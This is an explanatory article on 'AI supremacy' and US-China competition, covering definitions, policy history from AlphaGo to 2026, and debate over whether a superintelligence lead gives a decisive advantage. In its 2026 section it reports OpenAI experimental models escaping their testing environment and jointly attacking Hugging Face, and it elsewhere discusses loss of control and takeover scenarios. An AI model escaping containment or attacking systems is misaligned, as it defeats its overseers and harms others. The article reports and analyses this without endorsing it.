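# AI supremacy: how the prospect of machines surpassing people drives rivalry between states

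## What does "AI supremacy" mean?

"AI supremacy" has two meanings. It can mean that machines outperform people, at first in a single game and perhaps eventually at almost everything. It can also mean that one country dominates its rivals because it has the best artificial intelligence or makes the best use of AI. The first meaning has clearer names, "superhuman AI" and "superintelligence", so "AI supremacy" can be reserved for the second. The rivals are usually the United States and China.

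The connection between the two ideas shapes much of the politics of AI. If machines far more capable than people are possible, the first country to own them might be able to dominate all the others, and a government that believes this has a reason to hurry. But a government can want AI supremacy for ordinary reasons, such as richer companies and better weapons, without believing in superintelligence.

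Public language blurs the difference between machines surpassing people and one country surpassing others. The banner on *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official White House policy website, reads "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Superintelligence usually means machines that surpass humanity, but further down the page the prize is the largest "SI ecosystem", whose builder will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. That is a claim about a country's industry and its standing among other countries, and it could be true even if no machine ever surpassed people. Public language also mixes rivalry between states with the interests of companies. In a Fortune newsletter, Gordon (2023) quoted the stock analyst Dan Ives on an "A.I. arms race" between Washington and Beijing, then gave that rivalry as a reason for Ives's approval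 of Microsoft's potential $10 billion investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broadest term. The U.S. Code (15 U.S.C. § 9401) defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition covers both spam filters and chatbots. Most AI systems in the news are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

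A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT was at the frontier in 2022 but is now far behind it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. It comes up constantly in arguments about rivalry because chips are physical objects, which governments can stop at a border far more easily than ideas.

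Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree about which tasks should count and how to test them, so they may never agree on when AGI arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. A chess engine is not superintelligent because it outperforms people only at chess.

An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, is rapid progress in which AI builds better AI. A system that is good at AI research designs a successor that is better at it, and the cycle continues until chips, electricity, or time for experiments runs short. Nobody knows how far this process would go. It matters to states because a lead of a few months at the start could widen instead of closing.

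Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. A perfectly aligned weapon, for example, hits whatever its owner wants to hit. The worst failure of alignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. If a country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, only one of the two meanings of "AI supremacy" would apply, because the machines would be supreme and the country would have gained no supremacy over its rivals.

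### A chain of abilities, or one breakthrough

American officials mostly prefer the word "dominance". An executive order that President Trump issued on January 23, 2025, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order uses the U.S. Code's definition of AI, so read literally, the policy is to dominate the whole field, including everyday applications such as spam filters. A later order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains", which treats AI as a means to dominance in other areas. Neither phrase specifies how to tell when a country has achieved dominance.

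In *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI Supremacy*, a report for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Carchidi and Soliman (2024) argue that policymakers have no comprehensive idea of AI supremacy, and that US policy towards China therefore tends to lag behind each new innovation. They define supremacy as "the greatest relative ability of a state to manage the chain" that leads from basic research, through commercial products at scale and their defence uses, to the politics of how AI crosses borders. By this definition, excellent research alone is not enough for supremacy, and a country can lose it when a rival improves, even if its own ability has not declined.

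Carchidi and Soliman see five kinds of power at work along the chain: technical, commercial, defence, political and geopolitical. These can conflict. Their main case is a partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Washington had reason to restrict the partnership because it wanted to control where advanced chips went, but it also had reason to encourage it, to draw the United Arab Emirates away from Chinese technology. The companies later scaled back their large initial ambitions.

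The report gives Raven Sentry as a small American example of the step from research to defence. In 2020 US intelligence analysts hired Silicon Valley experts to train a model to predict attacks in Afghanistan, using data on past violence, weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Within months, the model was right about 70% of the time when it gave an attack its highest likelihood rating. Human analysts did about as well, but much more slowly.

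In the narrower definition, AI supremacy means reaching superintelligence first. On this view, the rest of the chain (research, products and weapons) hardly matters, because whoever has superintelligence first can use it to work on all three.

A country can lead by one of these standards and trail by the other. Chinese companies and institutions filed more than 38,000 patents on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, video or code) between 2014 and 2023, compared with 6,276 from the United States, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization. Carchidi and Soliman also credit China with getting models into commercial use quickly, and cite Kling, a video generator that the internet company Kuaishou built and released. Yet ChatGPT, which started the boom, was American, and Chinese firms were short of the most advanced chips. So in 2024 an analyst could have judged China ahead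 in patents, and perhaps in deployment, but behind in progress toward superintelligence.

That "perhaps" is needed because patent counts show little about the quality of the ideas, as the report warns, and because without good chips Chinese firms often could not turn an idea into a product. The evidence on deployment is also mixed. The report relies partly on a 2017 government plan, and in a footnote it cites the China analyst Wendy Chang, who found that China's uptake of generative AI had been "lukewarm".

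A country could also have AI supremacy by the narrow standard but not, at least at first, by Carchidi and Soliman's. This would happen if one of its laboratories built the first superintelligence while its firms and armed forces had barely learned to use ordinary AI. How much the difference would matter depends on whether superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

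The broad definition doesn't specify how much weight each link should get, so two analysts can accept all of it and still disagree about who is ahead. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes a similar complaint about the whole subject, saying there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". CEPA itself prefers to look at company revenue and market share, and it interprets the mixed data as showing that the United States leads. The narrow definition needs no weights, but until somebody builds a superintelligence, analysts using it can only rank countries by guessing which is closest.

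### Older kinds of supremacy

Before "supremacy" was applied to AI, it was applied to technology in general. The phrase "technological supremacy" dates from the 1950s, when America's rival was the Soviet Union. An education journal ran an article called "The Soviet challenge for technological supremacy" in September 1957, a month before Sputnik. The phrase was later applied to China. It has always been a loose term for being ahead across a broad range of technology, and Carchidi and Soliman's definition recognisably descends from it.

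"Air supremacy" is much stricter. In military usage, it is the highest level of control of the air, at which the enemy's air force can no longer interfere effectively. Air superiority, the level below, requires only that the enemy cannot interfere enough to stop operations. Commanders can tell which they have by what enemy aircraft manage to do. By this standard, having the "greatest relative ability" in AI would not amount to supremacy, since the runner-up might be close behind and able to interfere. The superintelligence version is closer to the military idea, because people who take it seriously imagine rivals with no effective answer.

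The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which a quantum computer performs some task, useful or not, that no ordinary computer could feasibly do. The term compares kinds of machine, not people or countries. It may have made "supremacy" sound more natural in technology reporting, but a direct influence on "AI supremacy" is hard to show. Talk of supremacy between states didn't depend on it, because the phrase "technological supremacy" was already decades old.

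### The quarrel over "race"

People who write about AI supremacy usually call the competition for it a race, or an arms race. The term "arms race" spread partly through a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, in which a group of AI and robotics researchers warned that the choice was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". Others then used the term for the opposite purpose. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, called for more American investment and said there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". By 2021, both critics and supporters of military AI were using the term as a catchphrase, as Scharre (2021) observed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

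Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that there is military competition in AI but no arms race. In an arms race, as the term is usually used, each side builds up weapons unusually fast in response to the other. AI fits this definition poorly because it is a general technology and, as CEPA points out, the leading companies are working for profit and are not building weapons. Scharre still sees dangers, including the loss of human control and the acceleration of warfare. He also warns that competitors who merely believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

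Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, had already criticized the label, but on policy grounds, after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that America was losing the AI arms race to China. They argued that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach. Someone could agree with them and still think Yang had described the facts correctly, or agree with Scharre about the facts and still want to compete hard.

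Even without the word "arms", "race" implies a finish line. Scharre is willing to call the competition a technology race, and Carchidi and Soliman report that his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* compares it to the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The space race had a clear finish, on the Moon. But Scharre is interested in the economic and security benefits it brought, and his account of AI power rests on four resources that a country can keep accumulating without reaching an end point: data, compute, talent and institutions.

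In a 2018 article that Carchidi and Soliman also discuss, the political scientist Michael Horowitz finds even the space race too narrow a comparison for AI, because only two countries competed in it. He prefers to compare AI to the technologies of the Second Industrial Revolution in the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. If he is right, there is no point at which a country wins at AI, just as there was none with electricity. Countries benefited from electricity to different degrees over decades, depending on how they used it.

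Micah Musser, then an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, went further in *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (The Diplomat, 2023). Senator Mike Rounds had responded to experts' calls for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments by concluding that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". Musser doubted that China was trying to leap ahead in language models. Chinese developers had concentrated more on computer vision, which interprets images. China's economy depends more on manufacturing than on the office work that chatbots do well, and its government, anxious about social stability, is wary of software that makes things up. Because he thought the two countries were pursuing different goals, Musser advised against calling their AI development a race.

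Some of Musser's evidence aged quickly. Carchidi and Soliman thought the situation had changed within two years of ChatGPT's release, as Chinese companies brought out competitive chatbots and video generators. His logical point has held up better, because two countries can both build language models and still want different things from them. Carchidi and Soliman accept this but do not think it rules out a race. They use "race" to mean states' efforts to lead the world in managing the whole chain, and countries with different needs can still be ahead of or behind each other in that. The race they describe is also a continuing ranking, with no end point.

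Of these versions, only the superintelligence one has a threshold that somebody could cross, but states can race without one. For judging whether competition is dangerous, the useful definition of a race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach the goal first. Both sides need only believe that such a goal exists. Calling a competition a race then requires evidence of that fear, since a country may be moving fast for unrelated reasons.

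Describing AI competition as a race has consequences for policy. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race", that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers. Both men draw their policy directly from the idea of a race, so their arguments are only as strong as the claim that there is a race to win.

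### How AI became "super intelligence"

The vocabulary became even harder to follow in September 2026. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that US documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'" (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'*, Washington Post). He signed an executive order to make the change a week later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had argued "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had asked his social media followers to choose between two names. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

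The order renames AI "super intelligence", or SI, but the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. Agencies must use it in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Stanciuc also reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. That period ended on November 28, and no draft appears to be public yet.

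The name "super intelligence" was already "an existing term of art", according to *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for the military news site Defense One. Using it for AI in general can therefore confuse readers. On September 23, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by two members of Congress to outlaw superintelligence in the older sense, which is one type of AI. Three days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) used the term in its headline to mean AI in general. Someone who read both might think that Washington was negotiating with Beijing over the same machines that Congress was being asked to ban.

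The two governments agreed to that dialogue during President Xi Jinping's state visit, but they describe it in different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints both official texts. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, while the Chinese text, from the State Council, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The texts differ in the same way on the agreement to open a communication channel for incidents, but their wording is otherwise nearly identical.

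Whether China accepted the new name is less clear than some American coverage suggested. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. But the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), said that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the two sides could talk further as the technology advances. That falls well short of adopting the term, and the state news agency's own announcement of the deal, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "AI" throughout.

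Readers comparing American statements from before and after September 2026 therefore need to allow for the change in terms. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, a web page at ai.gov, now describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". Under the order's definition, this is the same goal as the "global AI dominance" of January 2025, and it does not commit the United States to building machines that surpass people.

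## How did fears of superhuman machines enter great-power rivalry?

The idea of a machine that surpasses people is about half a century older than the idea that China might build one before the United States. The people who first described superintelligence were concerned with what the machine would do and said little about which country would own it. Governments began competing over AI for other reasons, mainly industry and weapons. Fears about superintelligence and competition between states did not become closely linked until the 2020s.

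### A machine without a rival

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

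Good required that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it" under control, a condition the philosopher Nick Bostrom included when he quoted the passage in a book. Even so, Good wanted such a machine built soon, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one.

Good's argument did not depend on a rival country, and no government acted on it. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) reproduces notes that Good wrote about himself in the third person in 1998. In them, he suspected that the word "survival" in his argument should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Hardly anyone saw the notes at the time, but researchers who oppose an AI race today have much the same worry.

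Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded Good's few paragraphs into a long argument and extended it to politics. Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world. He also pointed out that a government would have good reason to take over a private project if it saw the project getting close to superintelligence. He still mainly feared the machine itself, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would dominate its makers along with everybody else.

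The book's first influential readers ran technology companies. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In an email that became public through their later lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk in May 2015 that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Altman's email already combined the fear of a smarter machine with the fear of a stronger rival, though that rival was a company rather than a state.

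In October 2016, the Obama White House concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and over 280 million people there watched the match, according to Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's Chinese operations. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Chinese censors told websites not to show the match live.

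Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space. In July 2017, two professors who had advised the Chinese government similarly told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. AlphaGo was superhuman, though only at Go. Officials seem to have been alarmed that a foreign company had built it, and nothing in the policy that followed suggests that they feared the machine itself.

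AlphaGo's effect on Chinese policy is hard to establish. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already included AI in its 2015 guidelines for spreading internet technology through the economy. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which put those guidelines into practice, came out in May 2016, only about ten weeks after the match in Seoul. AlphaGo probably added urgency to a policy that was already under way.

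China's State Council released a much larger plan on July 20, 2017, less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. It appears in English as DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition", that the major developed countries were trying to "seize the initiative" with their own strategies, and that China therefore had to build a "first-mover advantage". It also acknowledged that Chinese researchers had produced no major original results in basic theory or core algorithms, that the country lagged in high-end chips, and that it had far too few top specialists.

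The plan set goals for three dates:

| Date | China's intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

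A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. These are industrial policy goals, and the scientific aims for 2030 include "brain-inspired intelligence" and "swarm intelligence", but not a machine that surpasses people. The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and wanted civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology with each other. At home, it expected AI to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in what groups of people think and feel.

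The State Council did discuss risks to jobs, privacy, the law and international relations, and asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable". Given the risks it listed, "controllable" probably refers to technology that the state can regulate, not to Good's problem of a machine cleverer than its makers.

Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. The industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), that gave more immediate guidance and some measurable targets. Chinese companies needed little encouragement. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) remarks that every mid-sized technology firm seemed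 to want to show off a self-driving car.

### Putin, Schmidt and the American response

On September 1, 2017, six weeks after China released its plan, Vladimir Putin spoke to Russian students at the start of the school year. He told them that AI offered colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world". He added, in a passage that people usually leave out when they quote him, that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led it would share its knowledge with other countries, as it did with nuclear technology. Russia was well behind both the United States and China, so he had an obvious reason not to want a single winner.

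When Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, he did not explain how, and he did not mention superintelligence. Musk responded three days later with a warning about the rivalry itself, saying that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, but Putin's remark mattered more abroad, where American writers cited it as evidence of what their country's rivals wanted.

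The Chinese plan had a larger effect in Washington, where people soon made it sound more aggressive than the translated text. At a security conference in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the Americans by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The State Council's goal for 2025 was to lead in only some technologies and applications. But Schmidt was still talking about industries and did not describe the plan as a bid for superintelligence.

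Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) introduced a wide public to the idea of two rival AI superpowers, China and the United States. Lee argued that researchers had already made the great discovery, deep learning, in which programs learn from large amounts of data, and that the next years would reward whoever applied it best. He thought this favoured China, which had fiercely competitive entrepreneurs, a supportive government and abundant data from mobile apps. He did not expect superintelligence for decades, if ever. His great fear was unemployment, which neither country could solve by beating the other. He estimated that within ten to twenty years machines would be technically able to do 40% to 50% of American jobs.

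Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wrote of a race for "AI supremacy" but said it was unlike the race to the Moon because AI was not a single breakthrough. Their recommendations fit that view and did not depend on machines surpassing people. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025, federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and American chip technology to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

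Much of the policy that followed concerned chips. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. The next month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department sharply restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department justified the restrictions by citing weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Sullivan's new standard would make sense to someone who expected an intelligence explosion, in which a small lead might grow quickly, but he did not give that as a reason.

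### The turn to AGI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, experts began to expect human-level machines sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The same team's survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

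At first, the fear of machines smarter than people brought rivals together. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China joined the United States and 26 other countries in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a different lesson in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI had dismissed him. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. His chapter on the intelligence explosion opens with Good's 1965 definition, and a later chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". Aschenbrenner feared that people might fail to control superintelligence and that China might steal the means of building it from poorly guarded American laboratories. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology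 safe, and he expected the government to take charge of the work by the end of the decade.

Rendall and colleagues cite both Aschenbrenner and Bostrom for the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Aschenbrenner named the countries involved, while Bostrom wrote mostly about unnamed "projects".

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, adopted the goal. In the leading recommendation of its November 2024 annual report, it asked Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. They proposed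 more ordinary means, namely long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in military procurement.

The 2024 commissioners wanted their country to be the first to build AGI, whereas Schmidt's commissioners in 2021 had wanted it to be good at AI in general and had said the competition was unlike the Moon race. The 2024 commissioners focused far more on the rival than on the machine, since a program for racing to AGI does little to address the fear that AGI will escape control.

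Congress did not create the program in the following year. In November 2025, President Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" at the Department of Energy and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But its goal differs from that of the earlier proposal. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using the department's supercomputers and data.

### DeepSeek and "Winning the Race"

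DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released a model called R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, which excluded earlier research and the cost of buying chips. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors doubted that AI would need so many expensive chips.

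The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Chinese company's program shocked Washington nine years after an American company's program had reportedly shocked Beijing. Politicians and investors mostly feared that China had caught up and that chip controls had failed to prevent it, and few feared what R1 could do. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company was aiming at AGI, but most of the talk in Washington was about cost, chips and market share.

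In response, the administration sought American dominance first by trying to slow China down, and then by trying to keep it as a customer. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it let the sales resume, and officials argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than to build their own.

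The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. Its more than 90 proposed actions fall under three aims: to speed up innovation, largely by removing regulation; to build data centres and the power supply to run them; and to sell American AI to allies while denying advanced technology to adversaries.

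Although the plan came eight months after the call for a Manhattan Project, it described a different prize. The winner would be the country with the largest "AI ecosystem", which the White House's policy website now calls an "SI ecosystem". The plan addressed some dangers from the most capable models, proposing tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and research on making AI easier to understand and control. But it presented winning mainly as a matter of industry and influence. So does the White House's later web page *Lead the World in SI*, which lists "super intelligence" beside digital assets and advanced manufacturing among the technologies in which it credits Trump with restoring American leadership.

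### "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

By 2026 American officials agreed that their country was ahead in AI but worried about whether it would stay ahead. In January Trump said "We're leading China by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated that claim half true. The United States had a commanding lead in chips, but experts and industry leaders thought the best Chinese models were only a few months behind.

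Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated that the United States controlled more than half of the world's AI computing power, up from over 30%, and would have 70% to 80% within a few years, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. He praised Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds weaknesses in software, as something that could help keep the country ahead of China. But only days earlier, he and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting about the cyberattacks that Mythos might make possible.

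In May, during a summit in Beijing, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" to maintain the US lead in AI, and that China wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. He added that the government was looking for the balance of innovation and safety that would let it "maintain our lead", according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. He therefore saw a role for safety in policy, but judged how much was right by its effect on the competition with China.

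Members of Congress used stronger language. Two days after Bessent's speech, at a discussion of export controls, Representative Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", and compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers, according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). His comparison makes a country superhuman, rather than a machine. Senator Jim Banks called the AI race a moral race as well as an economic and military one. The discussion took place at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Both men had sponsored bills to restrict chip sales to China, so their warnings were also arguments for that policy.

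That spring, Trump had put off signing a mild executive order on AI safety because he thought it might hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release but did not require them to. Company leaders used the language of rivalry too. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

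Fear of superhuman machines then returned, this time from within the AI laboratories. OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their secure testing environment, reached the internet and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the companies building the most advanced models to slow down. He worried that a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with China and Russia. Altman and Musk supported him. The three men's companies build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing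 China, as Stanciuc notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

On September 13, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI, wins". He said guardrails were possible, but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media. This was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In other posts he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and accused opponents of AI and data centres of a "SICK conspiracy", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

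Observers gave somewhat different reasons for Trump's opposition to an AI slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, stressed that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the contest with China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought the contest was only one of AI's attractions for Trump, along with huge construction projects, a booming stock market, technology executives competing for his attention, and a class of experts to defy. If Basu is right, Trump might have refused to slow down even without a Chinese rival.

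China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning on the day Trump spoke in Ireland. Chen called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and said that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order in China. He singled out Mythos and a hacking model from OpenAI, RTL Today reported. Mythos, which Bessent had welcomed as a way to keep America's edge, now alarmed Beijing. Like Trump, Chen feared a rival with powerful AI rather than AI that nobody could control.

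Trump has not explained what he means by winning. If he means what *Winning the Race* means, American companies would lose some sales and some influence over technical standards in a slowdown of several months, and they could later try to regain both. If he means superintelligence, the loss might be permanent, but he would also need a reason, beyond calling a takeover a hoax, to think that such a machine would obey the country that built it.

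## Would the first country to reach superintelligence dominate the others?

The argument for reaching superintelligence first rests largely on the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition.

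A country would need a very large advantage to dominate the others. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, whose members argued over whether the United States briefly had such an advantage after building the atomic bomb. One thought a ruthless America could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived losing a few cities too.

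A lead in AI would let one country dominate the others only if four conditions held. The country must be ahead when AI starts to speed up AI research, the speed-up must widen its lead, the country must turn that wider lead into economic or military power, and its rivals must fail to copy the technology or resist that power in time. These conditions are linked, because a very fast speed-up would also leave rivals less time to copy the technology and build defences. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast the speed-up would be.

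Ordinary technological leads rarely let one group dominate the rest. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a stronger objection to a company taking over the world than to a country doing so, because a country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold jump to match the rest.

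### How a lead could grow

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI would speed up its own development. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once AI systems can do research as well as experts, at about the cost of running today's systems, a single leading developer would have enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. These automated researchers would then build better ones.

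Whether this loop widens a lead depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) begins with the equation that most recent models use, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and a rival six months behind on the same curve always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If r is greater than 1, the leader's growth rate keeps rising and the rival's fraction shrinks. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warns that self-improvement could in this way make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even if the rival is only a few months behind.

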